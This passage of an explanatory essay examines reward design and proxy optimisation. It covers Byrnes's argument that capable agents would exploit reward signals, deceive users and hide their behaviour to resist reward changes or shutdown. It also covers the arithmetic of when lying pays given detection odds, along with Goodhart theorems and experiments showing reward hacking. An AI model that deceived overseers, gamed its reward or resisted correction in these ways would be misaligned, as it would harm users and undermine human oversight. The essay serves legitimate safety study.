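The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI may well work like this but says the reward scheme would make it dangerous. He first argues that a capable agent could exploit any of the signals. If the reward depends on step counts from a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also force the user to exercise endlessly and stop them from switching the agent off. An agent rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner.

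Adding user feedback gives the agent another signal to exploit, since the agent could pressure or deceive the user into reporting satisfaction. Silver and Sutton note that one could treat the feedback as the agent's single overall reward, and Byrnes replies that this version has the same flaw.

He thinks the two-level version doesn't help either. He imagines a system that sets the weights on 100 real-world measurements, though he admits that the essay is vague and he may have misread it. He calls the space of possible rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every possible set of weights leads a powerful agent to behave dangerously, a better way of choosing among them cannot make the agent safe.

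Byrnes's third point is that researchers may not always be able to correct an agent by changing its reward. Today they train an agent, notice bad behaviour, change the reward and try again, and he expects this to keep working for some time. But an agent that plans well enough would foresee that people might change its reward, and would treat this as an obstacle to its current goal. It might then hide what it was doing until nobody could stop it. Limiting the agent to rewards within the next hour would reduce the danger, but would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

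On a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that a system with human well-being as its overall goal would change its mix of signals once people showed distress. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that the idea needed much more research. Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, his general view is that people and machines can pursue different goals and still cooperate to their mutual benefit. Byrnes counters this line of thought with the example of European settlers in the Americas, who could have gained from peaceful trade but often gained more by taking land.

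Experiments already support the first part of the objection. El and Zou's models became more likely to misinform a simulated audience when approval was their only reward, and the audience could not report a harm it did not notice. Feedback can correct a bad set of weights only if users notice the problem and report it honestly and in time. Byrnes instead bases his prediction that an agent would resist correction on how he expects much more capable agents to plan. His claim that every set of weights is dangerous also goes beyond his examples, although he challenges Silver and Sutton to write down a reward that he cannot break.

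In a later essay, *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes explains why a larger penalty may not solve the problem. A reward that depends only on visible behaviour cannot distinguish lying from getting caught lying. If a lie gains the agent $b$ points, people detect it with probability $q$, and the penalty is $P$, lying pays whenever

$$b > qP$$

If a lie gains the agent a reward of 1, and the penalty is 10 with a 5 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty is only 0.5. A penalty above 20 would make lying unprofitable, but if the agent learns to hide its lies and detection falls to 1 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 100.

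Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists and suggests studying the human brain, because people can feel pride or shame about things nobody else will ever find out. He also sketches an agent that scores each plan on whether it will produce many paperclips and whether humans will remain in control throughout, then combines the scores. The second score has to cover the whole plan, because otherwise the agent could take control and hand it back at the end. He does not claim this is a finished solution.

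### When the people affected disagree

So far the weights have expressed the preferences of one person or one team. Suppose half the population in the epidemic example puts a weight of 0.7 on health and 0.3 on income, and the other half has the opposite weights. The first group scores A at 0.695 and B at 0.355, while the second scores A at 0.355 and B at 0.695. Both groups score C at 0.500. The next table shows three ways of combining the two groups' scores.

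| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the groups | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.500 | 0.475 |
| Score of the less satisfied group | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.500 | 0.405 |
| Product of the groups | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0.250 | 0.221 |

The same rules for combining signals apply here to groups of people. The average favours an extreme option that half the population ranks last, while the other two rules favour the compromise.

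Social choice theory studies rules for combining people's preferences. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if every person's preferences and society's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is. This is a strong argument for averaging, but the theorem does not determine the weights or show how to compare one person's scale with another's, which is a harder form of the normalisation problem.

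Rankings avoid that comparison and create other difficulties. Imagine three groups of equal size. The first ranks the policies A, C, B. The second ranks them C, B, A. The third thinks half-measures are the worst option and ranks them B, A, C. Two groups out of three then prefer A to C, two prefer C to B, and two prefer B to A, so majority voting goes round in a circle. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is a general problem. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent overall ranking while meeting three modest conditions:

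- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always decides.

People can also exaggerate the weights they want. If three people want health weighted at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5, and the third person can raise it to 0.57 by asking for 1. The median is 0.4 either way. Using the median removes the incentive to exaggerate when there is only one weight to set and everyone prefers values closer to their own ideal, but this result does not extend easily to setting many weights at once.

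Developers who train a reward model on many people's comparisons are using a voting rule, perhaps without knowing it. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) showed that the standard method implicitly ranks options by Borda count, which gives an option a point each time a person ranks it above another. Suppose 55 people rank three policies A, C, B and 45 rank them C, B, A. C wins with 145 points, ahead of A with 110 and B with 45. If B, which nobody ranked first, is removed, A beats C by 55 to 45.

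Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should openly choose whom to ask, what to ask them and which of these rules to use. According to Mathewson, rewards have historically come from researchers and experts in the game or task, which raises ethical questions when other people have to live with the results. A government that surveyed only employers about an epidemic would probably get a high weight on income under any of these rules.

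## Why optimising a proxy can lower the true objective

Even if everyone agrees on the weights, the combined reward is still a proxy, and training that raises it can make the real outcome worse. There are several mathematical explanations for this, which rest on different assumptions about what the reward leaves out, how its errors behave and which policies the agent can reach.

### Goals that the reward leaves out

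Suppose a town has 12 nurses to divide among a hospital, a vaccination clinic and home visits, and nurses can split their time. If the three services get $x$, $y$ and $z$ nurses, the true value of the care is

$$\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}+\sqrt{z}$$

so each extra nurse adds less than the one before. The town's simulator reports nothing about home visits, so the reward is only $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$. Training starts from the current staffing and moves nurses out of home visits.

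| Hospital | Clinic | Home visits | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.46 | 5.91 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The reward rises throughout, but the true value peaks at four nurses each. An extra nurse in a service that already has $x$ nurses adds about $1/(2\sqrt{x})$ to the true value. At the start this is 0.35 in the hospital or clinic and 0.18 in home visits, so the first moves out of home visits help. After the peak, each move loses more value than it adds, and the true value drops below its starting level once home visits have less than about 0.9 of a nurse. The harm depends on diminishing returns as well as on the missing signal, because the moves would make no difference if the true value were $x+y+z$.

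Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. They assume that:

- people value several qualities of the world, and more of any quality is better
- the proxy counts only some of these qualities, and rises with each one it counts
- resources are limited, and having more of any quality uses up more of them
- each quality has a lowest possible value
- the agent keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can be.

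Their first theorem is that if the process converges, every quality the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose one of them were still above its minimum. The agent could raise the proxy by lowering that quality slightly and spending the freed resources on a quality the proxy counts, so it would not yet have reached the proxy's maximum.

This may or may not be harmful, depending on how much the omitted qualities matter. A second theorem gives a condition under which harm is certain. For every level of true utility $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must be compact, which roughly means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than $u$. Some state in this set has the highest proxy value. If an omitted quality can fall far enough, the agent can raise the proxy above that value by sacrificing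 the quality, but only by leaving the set, so utility ends up below $u$. Because this holds for every $u$, the loss has no limit. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy avoids this guaranteed loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the proxy counts only the first two, optimising it raises true utility at first and then lowers it. The same happens when the proxy counts any other pair of these qualities.

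Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the lowest possible values may be high enough to prevent any loss. In Neth's example, people value happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ equally, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to $2^x+2^y\le 20$. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends at about (4.25, 0), a total of 4.25. Compactness holds wherever the world starts, but this result is an improvement if it started at (2, 2), with a total of 4, and a loss if it started at (3, 3), with a total of 6.

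The condition is too strong because it excludes any true utility with a lower limit. The value of the nurses' care can't fall below zero, so the second theorem does not cover the town, even though over-optimisation harms it. Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted quality is above its minimum today and that every feasible state with that quality at its minimum is worse than today's. The town meets this condition because it started at 5.66 and can reach at most 4.90 without home visits. A town that started with 11 nurses in the hospital and half a nurse in each other service would not meet it. That town's care is worth only 4.73 at the start, and training on the incomplete reward would leave it better off.

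Neth's condition is easier to check because it requires only a comparison with the present. Like the original theorems, it describes where optimisation ends but not how soon the decline begins. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises a related result by Wang and Huang, that an agent optimising a limited set of measurements must under-invest in the qualities those measurements omit.

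### Selecting for flattering errors

A reward can also mislead when it leaves nothing out, because every measurement contains some error. The policy with the highest score is likely to be good, but it's also likely to have had an error in its favour. Let the proxy $U$ be the true value $V$ plus an error $X$. If both have an average of zero, follow normal distributions and are independent, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(X)}\,u$$

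*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves a slightly more general form. If the true value and the error both have variance 1, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true value on average. For example, the best of 100 random policies will have a proxy score of about 3.5, of which about 1.8 is true value and the rest is error.

Averaging several signals of the same goal reduces the error. If $m$ signals each have an error variance of 1, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error variance of the average is

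$$\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}$$

| Signals averaged | Correlation of errors | Error variance | True value per proxy point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.62 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Averaging four reward signals with independent errors is a large improvement over using one. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging even an unlimited number of signals would do worse than averaging four with independent errors. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the signals share, such as a preference for long answers among language-model judges.

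Combining signals for different goals does not have the same benefit. Suppose a reward adds four signals for four unrelated goals, each with a true variance of 1 and an error variance of 1. The total has a true variance of 4 and an error variance of 4, so each proxy point still brings only 0.5 points of true value. An accurate energy meter does not correct a faulty measure of speed. A reward with many components can therefore look robust even though each goal depends on a single unreliable signal.

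Under these assumptions, selecting for a high proxy score leads to disappointing results but never does harm. A higher proxy score still means a higher true value on average, so choosing the highest score is the best use of the information. Gao and colleagues point out that if true reward falls while proxy reward rises, this kind of noise cannot be the only cause.

### Errors with heavy tails

The result changes if extreme errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than at any exponential rate. In symbols, for every $t>0$,

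$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty$$

A policy's proxy score is the sum of its true value and an error. If both are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, a score of 10 most likely consists of 5 points of each, because two fairly extreme values are far more probable than one very extreme value. If instead the error exceeds any number $x$ above 1 with probability $1/x^2$, an error of more than 10 occurs 1 time in 100, while a true value of more than 5 still occurs only about once in 3.5 million times. Almost every policy with a score of 10 then got it from a large error, and its true value is typically no better than average.

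When several signals are summed, the one with the heaviest tail can determine which policy scores highest. Dividing each signal by its standard deviation doesn't prevent this. If a simulator bug adds 1,000 points to one signal once in every 10,000 episodes, that signal has a standard deviation of about 10. After rescaling, the bug still adds 100 standard deviations, while signals without heavy tails rarely vary by more than 4.

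Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that staying close to the base policy may not help either. Suppose the base policy triggers a bug worth a million points once in a billion episodes. A new policy behaves identically except that it triggers the bug once in a thousand. Its average reward is about 1,000 points higher, but its KL divergence from the base policy is only

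$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-9}} + 0.999\ln 0.999 \approx 0.013$$

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed, then for any chosen average reward and any divergence limit, there is a policy that exceeds that reward and stays within that limit. If the heavy tail comes from the error and not from the true value, the true value of such policies ends up no higher than the base policy's. For example, a policy that behaves like the base policy in 999 episodes out of 1,000 has almost the same true value. The proof covers settings where each action has only one possible result and the reward depends only on the final state, as when a language model writes a text. It shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that ordinary training would usually find them.

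One test of whether real reward models have heavy tails used Starling 7B, an open reward model. Its scores were roughly normal across 16,000 texts written by another language model, and a deliberate search for high-scoring texts found no extreme rewards, though it covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Economic simulators are more at risk from heavy tails, because financial returns are known to have them. Capping the reward solves the mathematical problem, but it leaves a trading agent with no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

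According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimising a proxy remains useful if the true goal has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail grows heavier, the correlation between proxy and goal among top-scoring cases shrinks to zero, and further optimisation achieves nothing. In the worst cases, the correlation turns negative and further optimisation does harm.

### Errors that depend on the behaviour

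Errors without a heavy tail can also cause trouble if they are larger for some kinds of behaviour than for others. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value is normal with a variance of 1. Mediocre policies, with a true value between −1 and 1, have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other policies have no error. The error averages zero at every level of true value, so the proxy is unbiased. But a policy with a true value of 0 has about 1 chance in 700 of scoring above 6, while a policy whose true value exceeds 6 occurs about once in a billion times. The highest scores therefore go to mediocre policies. As the required score rises, the average true value of the policies that reach it approaches 1, the top of the mediocre range, whereas with independent normal errors it would keep growing. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but the better policies within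 the mediocre range are more likely to reach a very high score, which pulls the average towards 1.

The error may also be specific to one rare kind of bad behaviour. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives an example with three possible outputs and a reward that weights true quality at 0.6 and a spurious signal at 0.4.

| Output | True quality | Spurious signal | Reward |
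|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The third output is the worst but earns the most reward. If the base policy rarely produces it, a check on ordinary outputs will show reward and quality rising together, and training will then make the third output common. Raising the weight on quality to 0.62 would give the first output the highest reward, but nobody would know to do this without having seen the third. Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on the loss of a correlation that held under the base policy.

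### Rewards that cannot be hacked

One response is to look for a proxy that is safe however the agent trains. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards, this means there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

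$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a change that raises one can never lower the other.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each room at 1 point. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A reward that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the kitchen's 1 point of true value can't outweigh a difference in the rewarded rooms. Equal rewards for all three rooms are also unhackable if the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen's value rises to 3, the same rewards become hackable, because cleaning the other two rooms gets more reward than cleaning the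 kitchen but is worth 2.5 instead of 3.

These cases are safe only if the robot must either clean a room or not. If it can also act at random, the reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom becomes hackable. Under that reward, cleaning only the attic with a probability of 0.6 earns 0.6, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns nothing, but the owner values the first policy at 0.6 and the second at 1.

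Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The proof is simplest for an agent that can choose at random between two policies at the start and then follow the chosen one. If two rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Under the first reward, any other policy scores the same as a mixture that follows the best policy with some probability $\alpha$ and the worst otherwise. Under the second reward, the matching probability is $\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differed, a mixture with a probability halfway between them would score higher than the policy under one reward and lower under the other, which unhackability rules out. So $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal for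 every policy, and the two rankings are the same. A longer proof covers agents that choose actions at random separately in each state.

The problem remains even among policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. If the agent has a finite set of policies to choose from, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists, though it may leave out distinctions that matter.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of hackability is "arguably too strict". Suppose the true objective weights health and income equally, but the reward weights them at 0.51 and 0.49. The reward is higher for a policy that scores 0.51 on health and 0.4898 on income than for one that scores 0.5 on both. Choosing the first policy lowers the true objective by only 0.0001, but that is enough to make the reward hackable. The definition also ignores whether training would ever reach the policies that the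 two rewards rank differently. Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that a dish-washing reward would rank that achievement too low. They suggest ignoring small losses, or measuring how many pairs of policies the proxy ranks wrongly and how likely training is to encounter them.

The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for almost every hand-written reward, but whether training actually goes wrong depends on the path it takes.

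### Where the true return turns down

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this path geometrically. They represent a policy by its occupancy measure $\eta$, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected return is then a weighted sum,

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\eta^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

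so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. The possible lists form a solid shape with flat sides and with deterministic policies at its corners. Training on a proxy moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, and then along the side.

Suppose a walker on a flat map follows a proxy that rewards each step north, while the true objective rises fastest in the direction 53 degrees east of north. Walking 5 units north raises the proxy by 5 and the true objective by 3. The walker then meets a wall that runs 53 degrees west of north. Following it for another 5 units takes the walker both north and west, which raises the proxy by 3 but lowers the true objective by 1.4. The objectives are the same as before, but the wall has limited the directions the walker can take.

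This explains why the true return often rises before it falls. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees and training starts inside the shape, both returns improve at first. Each time the training path meets a new side, it turns further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy rises more slowly and the risk to the true objective grows. The true return is less likely to fall if the angle between the rewards is small.

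The same geometry gives a stopping rule. Suppose the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$. They should stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{J_{1}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1\rVert$$

The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of distance moved. On the right, $\lVert R_1\rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction after removing any part that affects all policies equally. On the map this length is 1 and $\sin 53°$ is 0.8, so the threshold is 0.8. Walking north gains 1 per unit, so the walker continues. Following the wall would gain only 0.6, so the walker stops at the wall. If the limit were 30 degrees, the threshold would be 0.5, and following the wall would be safe for any true objective within that limit.

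Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, randomly generated environments and branching trees, with pairs of randomly generated rewards. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. That figure can't be applied to rewards that people design, because those are not random. The stopping rule prevented a fall every time, but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

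The rule also requires a reliable upper bound on the angle, and designers who could set one would already know a lot about the true objective. If the real angle is larger than they assume, the guarantee no longer holds. In a large simulator, the occupancy measure also takes a lot of computation to estimate.

### Measured curves

Gao and colleagues measured how optimising language models against a proxy first raises and then lowers the true objective. Asking people to judge every output would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, to stand in for human judgement.

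1. The gold model compared pairs of answers and marked the better one, producing 100,000 comparisons.
2. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from these comparisons. These were the proxies.
3. A language model optimised its answers for a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.
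4. The gold model scored the results.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two simple formulas fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. The first term describes the early gains, and the second describes the growing loss from over-optimisation. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. For invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the score reaches its maximum of 1.25 at about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 by 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

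Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak and slowed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the initial policy. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-$n$ sampling for a similar gain, so the same KL divergence can reflect very different amounts of optimisation depending on the method.

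These experiments used GPT-3 models, and the gold standard was another neural network of the same kind, so they do not show how far human ratings would have fallen. However, independent, light-tailed noise alone cannot explain the results. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on the behaviour, because the reward models they examined did not appear to have heavy tails.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a policy on human preferences without a separate reward model. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the decline. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation,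 but each round helps less than the one before.

More data also brings diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gold score grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. On that curve, increasing $M$ from 600 to 10,000 brings about half of the total improvement, and increasing it from 10,000 to 300,000 brings the rest. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact formula is uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that larger judges and larger policies were associated with higher gold scores across 16 combinations. It does not claim a universal law, partly because the same model selected which versions of each policy to report and measured the final results.

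*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true reward can rise and then fall, rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

### When optimising a proxy is harmless or best

A proxy can be numerically wrong and still be harmless. If it equals the true reward plus a constant, or the true reward multiplied by a positive constant, it ranks outcomes correctly, and optimising it is as good as optimising the true reward.

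Leaving a goal out of the proxy does no harm if the agent can't affect that goal, or if pursuing the other goals doesn't set it back. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the omitted qualities stay fixed and the proxy values the others correctly, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. The omission is sometimes harmless even when the goals compete. In one of Neth's examples, the true value is $x+2y$, resources limit $x+y$ to 5, and the proxy counts only $y$. Putting all the resources into $y$ maximises both the proxy and the true value, because a unit of $y$ is worth twice as much as a unit of $x$.

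Optimising a proxy can also be the best option under uncertainty. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, with a 60 per cent chance that it is behind the first, and nobody can find out more before choosing. Treating "open the first door" as the goal will fail 40 per cent of the time, but no other choice does better on average.

Whether optimising the most probable reward gives the best expected result depends on the available actions. Suppose designers assign a probability of 60 per cent to one possible true reward and 40 per cent to another. Action A earns 1 under the first and 0 under the second, B does the reverse, and C earns 0.8 under either. Optimising the more probable reward selects A, which has an expected value of 0.6, while optimising the probability-weighted average selects C, which has an expected value of 0.8. The average is still a proxy because it matches neither possible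 reward, but no other reward would lead to a better expected result.

Finally, a flawed proxy can be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too far. The town gained from its incomplete reward until it had moved four nurses out of home visits. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. The paper also proves what it calls Goldilocks' law, that however little information people can supply, some proxy leads to better results than today's if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The proof shows that such a proxy and limit exist, but not how designers would find them.

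## What happened when combined rewards were optimised

The theory explains how optimising a combined reward can do harm, but not how often it does. Researchers have studied two causes in experiments. Some built rewards with the wrong weights or measurements and checked whether training on them lowered the true objective. Others started with mostly sound signals and found that the rule for combining them caused the harm.

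### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote a true reward for each of four simulators, and nine proxy rewards that differed from the true ones. The traffic simulator mixes cars that imitate human drivers with a few that the policy controls. In the epidemic simulator, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the policy tightens or relaxes social distancing each day. The glucose simulator models a person with type 1 diabetes, and the policy chooses an insulin dose every five minutes. The fourth simulator is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river shooting enemies.

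Each proxy either gave a relevant signal too little weight (wrong weight), replaced or omitted a signal (wrong measure), or took a measurement in only part of the simulated world (wrong scope). Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on each proxy and scored the policies on the true reward. The largest network had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulator.

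| Simulator | Fault | Proxy reward | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Wrong weight | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Wrong weight | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Wrong measure | Average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Wrong scope | Speed near the merge only | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Wrong weight | Penalises illness too little | No | No |
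| Epidemic | Wrong measure | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Wrong weight | Counts smooth movement too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Wrong measure | Survival without shooting instead of game score | No | No |
| Glucose | Wrong measure | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, the fall was sudden. At a certain size, the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour, which raised the proxy reward sharply and lowered the true reward. A designer who tested only small networks and extended the trend would not have expected this. The true reward also fell when Pan and colleagues let the traffic policy control acceleration more finely, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

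### The car that would not merge

The clearest sudden change came from the traffic proxy that replaced journey time with average speed. The policy controlled a car joining a highway from a slip road. With a small network, the car merged and slightly slowed the traffic behind it, but with a larger one it stopped on the slip road and stayed there, so the cars on the highway never had to slow down.

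An invented example shows why the two measures disagree. Suppose 20 cars are on a one-kilometre stretch of highway and one car is waiting to join. If it merges, the others drive at 25 metres per second and it averages 20. If it stays stopped, the others drive at 30, and it is still waiting after ten minutes.

| | Car merges | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 24.8 m/s | 28.6 m/s |
| Average journey time | 40 seconds | At least 60 seconds |

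A stationary car counts as a single zero among 21 speeds, so it can lower the average only slightly, but its journey time has no upper limit. The two measures give similar rankings as long as every car keeps moving, which is probably why average speed looked like a reasonable substitute.

A positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards does not rule out this sort of failure. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of each policy they checked. It was negative for the merging car, but strongly positive in most other cases, including some where training on the proxy lowered the true reward. A correlation measured under one policy may not hold under another.

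### When the true reward is open to dispute

In the epidemic simulator, the proxy counted public health and the economy but left out political backlash against restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than small ones. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the larger networks scored well on both proxy signals. Their true reward was lower because it also penalised strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection.

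Some people would prefer the larger network's policy, since it achieved better health with fewer restrictions overall. It counts as a failure only because Pan and colleagues included political cost in the true reward. They did so because restrictions without visible danger can cause unrest, but the size of that cost is a judgement.

The glucose case has a similar problem. The proxy measured the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment for a patient who is short of money. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood glucose but used so much insulin that treatment cost more, though many patients would willingly pay the difference. Both cases show that training improves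 what the proxy measures at the expense of what it omits, but neither shows that people would be worse off by every standard.

A wrong measure can also be harmless. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving and penalised it for shooting, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, gaining points by passing more checkpoints. However, some agents found a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game ran on. This earned a high proxy reward because a plane that never moves is in no danger.

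### Whether wrong weights are safer than wrong measures

Only one of the four wrong weights lowered the true reward, compared with four of the five other faults. Four cases are far too few to show that wrong weights are generally less harmful, though that would be convenient because weights are hard to get exactly right. If the five harmful cases were spread at random among the nine proxies, wrong weights would do at least this well one time in six. The observed rate of one in four is also statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 81 per cent.

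The nine proxies were not a random sample either, because Pan and colleagues chose how wrong to make each weight. A larger error might have done more harm, up to the extreme case of a zero weight, which removes the signal.

The cases listed as harmless still had some problems. The table shows the effect of larger networks. When Pan and colleagues instead trained for longer on the Riverraid proxy with the wrong weight, the true reward rose at first and then fell. They also labelled traffic policies as acceptable or problematic, to test methods of detecting bad ones. For each of the two traffic proxies with a wrong weight, at least 70 per cent of those labelled were problematic. The labels compare policies with each other and don't show that a policy failed in absolute terms, but they are a reason not to treat a wrong weight as safe.

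### Why the easier signal wins

Combining two accurate signals can also cause harm. Li and colleagues analyse this by generalising the three-action model they used to study small weights under GRPO. The primary signal might be correctness and the auxiliary signal brevity. As before, a primary action targets the first signal, an auxiliary action targets the second, and a third action earns nothing. In the general version, the primary and auxiliary actions can each satisfy both signals, with probability $\eta$. When they do not, the auxiliary action always earns the auxiliary reward, and the primary action earns the primary reward with probability $\rho$.

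| Outcome | Auxiliary action | Primary action |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals | $\eta$ | $\eta$ |
| Auxiliary signal only | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
| Primary signal only | 0 | $(1-\eta)\rho$ |
| Neither | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |

A combination rule $f$ is symmetric if swapping the two signals leaves the reward unchanged, so that $f(1,0)=f(0,1)$. A sum with equal weights is one example. Under any symmetric rule, the auxiliary action's expected reward exceeds the primary action's by

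$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big]$$

If the rule rewards success on one signal alone, this is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.9$, the average reward under the sum is 1.10 for the auxiliary action and 1.01 for the primary action, which is lower only because the primary action sometimes fails.

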